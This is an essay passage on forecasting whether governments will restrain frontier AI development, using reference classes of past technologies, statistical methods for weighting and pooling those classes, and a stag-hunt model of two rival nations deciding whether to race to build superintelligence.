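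Past technologies don't supply the missing data, because there are dozens of them rather than tens of thousands. The proof also assumes that the old and new cases come from the same population, which is what the two sides dispute.

Some smaller questions about AI come in large numbers, such as whether each of several hundred bills will pass, whether a company will meet a safety deadline, or whether a shipment of chips will reach a banned buyer. Over time, forecasters' results can show whose methods work on such questions. Someone would still have to judge how far that skill carries over to the question of control.

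### Fixing the rules before looking at the outcomes

A forecaster who already knows how the cases turned out can make almost any class look good. In the illustrative example, suppose someone searches until they find a feature that the six restrained weapons share and the other 28 technologies lack, even one as meaningless as the number of letters in the name. Sorting by that feature fits the outcomes perfectly with only two estimated rates, so the AIC falls from 17.5 to 4.

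The formula penalises a model for having a second rate, but it doesn't account for the search that led to that model. *Simplicity and the Sub-Family Problem for Model Selection* argues that criteria like AIC can't correct for overfitting when people design a model around data they have already seen, or try too many models without a good reason for each.

The remedy is to write down which cases count, and how to use them, before checking the outcomes. Green and Armstrong decided how to use their cases by choosing a forecasting rule in advance. Afterwards they tried four other rules, which were right only 39% or 40% of the time. If one had been right 55% of the time, they could not have known whether it was a better rule or just fit those eight conflicts by chance.

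A forecaster might build a reference class for AI from every technology that a national legislature or an international conference formally considered restricting between 1850 and 2000 because of the harm it might do. The class would include submarines, poison gas, aircraft and nuclear weapons. It would leave out ploughs, which nobody tried to stop, and Britain's ban on exporting machines, which came earlier and protected a monopoly. It would also miss weapons that armies quietly gave up.

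Forecasters can't be completely unaware of how famous cases turned out. Anyone who writes a rule for selecting weapons cases, for example, knows what happened to the atomic bomb. Forecasters can reduce this problem by taking cases from records that other people compiled for other reasons, such as conference agendas and parliamentary indexes, where most entries will be too obscure for them to know the outcome.

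### A procedure for AI

No single rule selects the right class for AI, but a forecaster can combine the useful parts of several.

1. Define the outcome and the period. "People control AI" is too vague to check. "No developer trains a system above a stated level of capability for ten years after governments agree to prevent it" is specific enough.

2. Fix the unit. For that outcome, the unit should be an attempt by governments to prevent development. Counting treaties or warheads would answer a different question. If several attempts were closely linked, as decisions about the bomb were, the forecaster should decide beforehand whether to count them as one.

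3. State the causal features, and explain why each should help or hinder restraint. There should be very few of them. Three yes-or-no features divide 34 cases into eight groups with about four cases in each, which is already thin.

4. List the cases before scoring them. The forecaster should publish the inclusion rule and the full list, then give the scoring to someone else, ideally someone who doesn't know which result the forecaster expects.

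5. Have opponents nominate cases. Green and Armstrong recommend that an administrator who can't find unbiased experts should take advice from experts with opposing biases when describing the situation, and the same approach makes sense for choosing cases. Mechanize's founders could nominate technologies that spread despite attempts to stop them, and Maas could nominate ones that people held back. Every case that fits the rule goes on the list, whoever nominated it. If the two sides can't agree on the rule itself, the forecaster should calculate the rate under each version and publish both.

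## How to weigh several reference classes

Publishing a separate rate for each version of the rule is honest, but a government deciding whether to seek a treaty may still want a single number. To produce one, a forecaster has to combine reference classes that have different rates. Several respectable methods for doing this give very different answers for AI.

David Manheim, a successful competitor in forecasting tournaments, recommends using several reference classes in *Multitudinous outside views* (2020). One of his examples is how long the North Korean dictator Kim Jong Un will live. Life expectancy for North Korean men is 68 years, but Kim's father lived to 70 and his grandfather to 82. Dictators might be a better class. So might dictators with small nuclear arsenals who know that rebels killed Libya's Muammar Gaddafi after he gave up his nuclear programme, though Kim is the only member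 of that class.

Manheim argues that people always rely on a theory when they choose a reference class, even if they never state it. A demographer who uses life expectancy to make a forecast about a dictator assumes that dictators die of much the same causes as other men, while a political scientist who uses the record of past dictators assumes that the survival of the regime matters more. For AI, Manheim guessed that the economist Robin Hanson would choose technologies that were called revolutionary before they attracted much investment, and that Yudkowsky would choose the evolution of intelligence. AI has since attracted too much investment to fit the first class.

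### A causal model before weights

One of Manheim's readers offered $100 to anyone who could solve the problem of choosing a reference class. Another suggested weighting each class by its relevance. Manheim replied that weights are better than nothing but not the right answer, and that a forecaster first needs a model of what causes the outcome.

He illustrates this with Tesla's share price, which was about $1,800 when he wrote. It had been between $200 and $1,000 for 90% of the previous year, so past prices were a useless guide. A forecaster who treats the price as a random walk, in which each day's change is independent of the last, can instead use the size of past changes, and similar companies' shares can help to estimate that size. With this model, the choice of companies matters much less.

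Forecasters don't have to choose between two reference classes if each is evidence about a different step. For example, restraint on AI might require rival governments to agree to a limit, and the limit to then survive ten years of commercial pressure. Past arms talks are evidence about the first step, and the spread of general-purpose technologies is evidence about the second. If, to use made-up numbers, forecasters estimate a 40% chance of agreement from the talks and a 25% chance that an agreed limit survives from the commercial record, the chance of both is 10%.

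The model can also be wrong. Governments that expect companies to evade a limit may never start talks, so the two steps aren't independent. A list of necessary steps can also make an outcome look less likely than it is if the forecaster overlooks other routes to it. For example, a serious accident might lead each government to stop its own companies without any agreement.

*Model Combination and Adjustment* (2013) recommends combining the reference classes and then adjusting the result. Someone choosing a restaurant might predict how much they will enjoy the food by combining online reviews, a friend's opinion and their own liking for Asian food. If they have just eaten a miracle fruit, which makes sour food taste sweet for about an hour, they should adjust that prediction, because none of those sources covers meals eaten under its effect.

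With AI, the adjustment could easily be larger than the forecast it starts from. In *If AI is normal technology, history is not reassuring* (2026), Manheim argues that farming and industrialisation harmed most of the people who lived through their arrival, and that AI may do the same. But he concedes that such revolutions are so few and so different from each other that a forecaster's views about what is changing could outweigh the base rate. A forecaster who can adjust freely can also return to their original belief. If forecasters record the combined figure before adjusting it and give a reason for each change, readers can at least see how much of the forecast comes from history.

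### Weights for similarity and sample size

*Combining forecasts* gives a worked example of weighting. The question was whether a celebrity's autobiography, which had just been the best-selling non-fiction book on Amazon, would be in the top three a week later. Five of the 15 books in the top three in recent weeks had stayed there. One of the five books that had been first was still in the top three. Two narrower classes had only four and two members.

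The forecaster gave each class a weight that fell as two kinds of error rose. One is the error from a small sample. The other is the likely gap between the class's true rate and the chance for this particular book, which the forecaster has to guess. As a formula,

weight = 1 / (*g*² + *p*(1 − *p*)/(*n* − 1))

where *g* is the guessed gap, *p* is the rate in the class and *n* is the number of cases. After correcting one class for a suspected bias, the forecaster got 34%. A colleague noticed that autobiographies tend to stay near the top for a while and that readers particularly liked this one, put the chance well above 50%, and was right. Knowing one more relevant fact was worth more than better weights, which supports Manheim's advice to look for causes.

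The same formula works for the two illustrative classes used to compare models, in which people held back none of 24 general-purpose technologies and six of ten dangerous weapons. A rate of exactly 0% would wrongly imply no sampling error, so it is better to estimate the rates with Laplace's rule first. If people held back *s* of *n* cases, the rule gives a rate of (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2), which is 1/26 = 3.8% for the general-purpose technologies and 7/12 = 58.3% for the weapons.

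| Guessed gap between the class's rate and the chance for AI | Weight on general-purpose technologies | Forecast that people hold back AI |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percentage points for both classes | 76% | 17% |
| 30 points for general-purpose technologies, 10 for weapons | 29% | 43% |
| 10 points for general-purpose technologies, 30 for weapons | 91% | 9% |

If the forecaster considers both classes equally similar to AI, the general-purpose technologies get three times as much weight, because there are more of them and their outcomes are all the same. But the outcomes are uniform because of the selection effect in Suleyman's list, so the list's main defect increases its weight. A forecaster could correct for this by raising the 3.8% before weighting it, but nobody knows by how much.

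### Averaging probabilities or log-odds

Two forecasters who agree on the weights can still disagree about what to average. The simplest method is to average the probabilities, so 3.8% and 58.3% with equal weights give 31%.

The main alternative is to average the *log-odds*, which are the logarithms of the odds, and convert the result back to a probability. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so 3.8% is odds of 1 to 25, or 0.04, and 58.3% is odds of 7 to 5, or 1.4. For two classes with equal weights, averaging the log-odds is the same as multiplying the odds and taking the square root. The square root of 0.04 × 1.4 is about 0.237, which is a probability of 19%.

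| Weight on general-purpose technologies and on weapons | Average of probabilities | Average of log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 90% and 10% | 9% | 5% |
| 50% and 50% | 31% | 19% |
| 10% and 90% | 53% | 50% |

Averaging log-odds gives more influence to probabilities close to 0% or 100% than averaging the probabilities themselves. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) gives the example of two experts who put an event at 0.1% and 50%. Averaging their probabilities gives about 25%, while averaging their log-odds gives about 3%. The argument for the lower figure is that an expert needs much stronger evidence to reach 0.1% than to stay at 50%. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) shows that if the experts start from the same probability, averaging their log-odds amounts to averaging the strength of their evidence.

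*Average probabilities, not log odds* objects that averaging log-odds can produce probabilities that don't add up to 100%. Suppose exactly one of three events will happen, and each of three experts gives a different event a 50% chance and the other two 25% each. Averaging the log-odds gives each event 32.5%, for a total of 97.5% instead of 100%. A reader suggested scaling the figures up so that they total 100%. The reply was that the probability of the first event would then depend on whether anyone had asked about the other two.

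According to the same essay, averaging probabilities is right when one of several models is roughly correct and the forecaster doesn't know which. Suppose AI will behave like either past general-purpose technologies or past weapons, with equal probability. The chance of restraint is then the average of 3.8% and 58.3%, or 31%.

That matches how the two camps argue, since each thinks its own class is the right one. It describes AI less plausibly, because AI is both useful and dangerous, and both traits should affect whether people restrain it. Averaging log-odds allows for two influences that pull in opposite directions, but it assumes that the result lies between them. None of the 34 cases involves a technology with both traits, so they can't show whether that assumption is correct.

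Studies of forecasting don't settle the matter. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* cites work in which averaging log-odds did very well on real data. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) quotes an older conclusion that simple averages of probabilities do at least as well as more complex methods, but adds that these averages tend to be too cautious. Such studies mostly combine forecasts from people who each know something different. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (Satopää and Ungar, 2015) proves that no weighted average makes full use of what such people know. For example, if two people start at 50% and independent evidence moves each of them to 25%, someone with all the evidence would go down to 10%. The estimates from the two illustrative classes can't reinforce each other in this way, because the classes come from dividing one set of 34 cases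 in two.

The log-odds method is also very sensitive to how the forecaster treats a record with no successes. Some statisticians prefer to add half an imaginary success and half a failure instead of one of each, which lowers the first rate from 3.8% to 2%. The average of the probabilities stays at 31%, but the log-odds estimate falls from 19% to 15%. If the forecaster used the uncorrected rate of 0%, the log-odds estimate would be 0% however little weight the general-purpose technologies had.

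The table's forecasts range from 5% to 53%, all from the same historical facts. The result depends mostly on the weights and the pooling rule, so a forecaster should report the whole range and explain which choices lead to each end. A reader who sees only "31%" can't tell that another forecaster could have reached 9% with the same evidence.

### Letting small classes borrow from larger ones

The classes that resemble AI most closely tend to be the smallest. A *hierarchical model* deals with this by treating the classes as members of a larger family. It estimates a common rate for the family and moves each class's own rate towards it, with the rates of small classes moving furthest. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) calls this "borrowing strength".

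*Hierarchical Models* describes the textbook example, which comes from the statisticians Bradley Efron and Carl Morris. They used 18 baseball players' first 45 attempts in the 1970 season to predict how each would bat for the rest of it. Roberto Clemente hit safely in 40% of his first 45 attempts, far above the group's average of about 27%, but in only 35% afterwards. Moving every player's early figure towards the group average cut the total squared error by more than two thirds.

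A simple version of the method adds *K* imaginary cases to each class and assumes that the outcome occurred in them at the common rate, *m*. If the outcome occurred in *s* of the class's *n* real cases, the estimate is (*s* + *Km*)/(*n* + *K*). Laplace's rule is the special case in which *m* is 50% and *K* is 2.

In the next table, *m* is 30%, the average of the two illustrative classes' uncorrected rates. The table also adds a class of two technologies that were both general-purpose and dangerous: aircraft, which governments failed to stop from bombing cities, and gene-splicing, which biologists paused in 1974.

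| Class | Held back | Own rate | Estimate if *K* = 2 | Estimate if *K* = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose technologies | 0 of 24 | 0% | 2% | 14% |
| Dangerous weapons | 6 of 10 | 60% | 55% | 40% |
| Both general-purpose and dangerous | 1 of 2 | 50% | 40% | 32% |
| Frontier AI, as a class of its own | No cases | None | 30% | 30% |

The right value of *K* depends on how much the classes' true rates differ. If the rates are close together, each class should borrow a lot from the others. With many classes, like the 18 players in Efron and Morris, the data show how close the rates are, but with few, the choice of *K* depends mostly on the forecaster's assumptions. Gelman (2006), in *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models*, writes that it is hard to decide from the data alone how much to borrow when there are only one or two groups. He also worries that a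 common default makes groups borrow too little when there are four or five.

The method also assumes that the forecaster has no reason, apart from the data, to expect a higher rate in one class than in another. That is reasonable for baseball players if the forecaster knows nothing else about them, but people who argue about AI think they know a lot about why ploughs spread and poison gas mostly did not. *Quasi-Bayesian Hierarchical Models* (2026) concludes that borrowing is most likely to help when a group's own data are noisy and the common value is close to that group's true value. The first condition clearly holds for technologies like AI, but nobody knows whether the second does.

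If frontier AI is a class of its own, it has no past cases, so its estimate is the common rate. That rate depends on how the forecaster draws the other classes. Suppose the forecaster splits the ten weapons into two classes of five, each with three weapons that people held back. If every class counts equally, the common rate becomes the average of 0%, 60% and 60%. The forecast for AI rises from 30% to 40%, although nobody has learned anything new about weapons or AI.

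### When a forecast changes the outcome

A government's forecast of what its rival will do can affect what both of them do, whereas a weather forecast doesn't affect the weather. Carlsmith illustrates this with hypothetical numbers for two countries that could each rush to build superintelligence. The chance of human extinction is 50% if a country builds it first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes.

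To compare the choices, we also need to know how much the country values each outcome in which people survive. Suppose it values a world it leads at 1, a world its rival leads at 0.5, a shared order at 0.75, and extinction at 0. Suppose also that rushing is worth 0.5 whatever the rival does. Carlsmith doesn't specify any of these values.

| | Rival holds back | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675 | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 |
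| **Rush** | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 | 0.5 |

The country does best by matching its rival, as in Grace's model with a 50% risk. Game theorists call this a *stag hunt*, after two hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. A stag hunt is more hopeful than a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting no matter what the other does.

If *q* is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 0.675*q* + 0.2(1 − *q*). This exceeds 0.5 only if *q* is greater than 0.3/0.475, or about 63%.

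Suppose both governments estimate *q* from history. Both hold back if they use a class in which rivals held back 70% of the time, but both rush if the figure is 30%, and their race becomes another failure in the historical record. A pessimistic reference class can therefore help cause the race it leads governments to expect. Carlsmith makes the same point about attitudes. A country that assumes its opponents will defect, and acts accordingly, may turn out to be right.

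In this model, a forecast of 30% or 70% becomes wrong once both governments act on it, because the true chance becomes 0% or 100%. Real governments are less predictable, because they have other sources of information and some officials won't believe the forecast. A frightening forecast can also provoke people into preventing what it predicts. President Kennedy, for example, used his warning about the spread of the bomb to argue for a test ban.

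None of this justifies publishing an optimistic number that the evidence doesn't support. If the true chance that the rival holds back is 40%, a country can expect 0.39 by holding back and 0.5 by rushing. Carlsmith also points out that a government which doesn't believe AI is dangerous may rush regardless of what anyone else does, in which case a forecast about rivals wouldn't change its decision.

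Governments can do more by changing the threshold. If inspectors could warn a country early enough to raise the value of holding back while its rival rushed from 0.2 to 0.4, the country would need to be only 36% confident that its rival would hold back. Counting chips might provide such a warning, but voluntary pledges like those of 2026 probably would not. The threshold also depends on how much each government wants to lead. A country that valued survival equally under anyone's leadership would need to be only 20% confident.

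The model may also make rushing look too attractive. Two countries racing could be more dangerous than one building alone, because either might lose control of its system. If this danger lowered the value of rushing against a rushing rival below 0.2, holding back would be better whatever the rival did. Carlsmith describes this possibility too.

Because forecasts can have these effects, a forecaster should give conditional forecasts where possible. Separate estimates for rivals that could inspect each other and rivals that couldn't are more useful to a government than a single estimate such as "Rivals hold back 30% of the time." They also show the government a condition it could change.

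### Testing the weights on past technologies

A forecaster can check the weights without waiting to see how AI turns out by using cross-validation, which means hiding each past technology in turn and predicting what happened to it from the rest. In *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017) use this procedure to set the weights, a method called *stacking*. It scores each prediction by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, then chooses the weights with the best average score. They recommend it when none of the competing models is likely to be exactly true, which surely applies to every simple model of restraint.

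On the illustrative cases, two separate classes do better than one pooled class on this test, as they do on the AIC. If we hide one general-purpose technology and predict its outcome from the other 23, we get a 96% chance that it spreads, compared with 80% if we predict from the pooled class. Over all 34 cases, the geometric mean of the probabilities assigned to the actual outcomes is 78% with separate classes and 61% with the pooled class. Stacking would put all the weight on the separate classes.

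A biased list can still produce a good score. Most of the hidden cases are general-purpose technologies, and hiding them one at a time doesn't account for any that are missing from the list because people stopped them early.

The test also can't show how much weight each class should get for AI, because sorting the 34 cases by general usefulness still gives the same predictions as sorting them by danger. But for technologies with both traits, such as aircraft and gene-splicing, sorting by usefulness gives a 3.8% chance of restraint, while sorting by danger gives 58.3%.

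A forecaster could keep those rates fixed and test them on aircraft and gene-splicing. Aircraft count as a failure of restraint. Gene-splicing is harder to score because the pause lasted only months.

| How the forecaster scores gene-splicing | Which rule fits the two cases better | Stacking weight on the weapons class | Forecast for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held back | Sorting by danger, by 6.6 to 1 | 85% | 50% |
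| Not held back, because the pause was too short | Sorting by general usefulness, by 5.3 to 1 | 0% | 4% |

One debatable judgement about events in the 1970s moves the forecast from 50% to 4%. Neither figure deserves any confidence.

*Uncertainty in Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation Based Model Comparison* (Sivula, Magnusson and colleagues, 2020) finds that the uncertainty estimate from leave-one-out cross-validation can be badly wrong when the models make similar predictions, when they fit the data poorly, or when there are few observations. All three conditions are likely with past technologies. The paper also finds that the method can't reliably detect small differences between models when there are few observations.

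Forecasters can use a few dozen cases to detect a badly wrong rule, such as one that gives every technology the same chance of restraint, and to identify the disputed cases that historians most need to investigate. But that is too few to settle whether the weapons class should get 30% or 60% of the weight. If there were 20 or 30 technologies that were both general-purpose and dangerous, forecasters could use the rate of restraint among them and would hardly need the weights.
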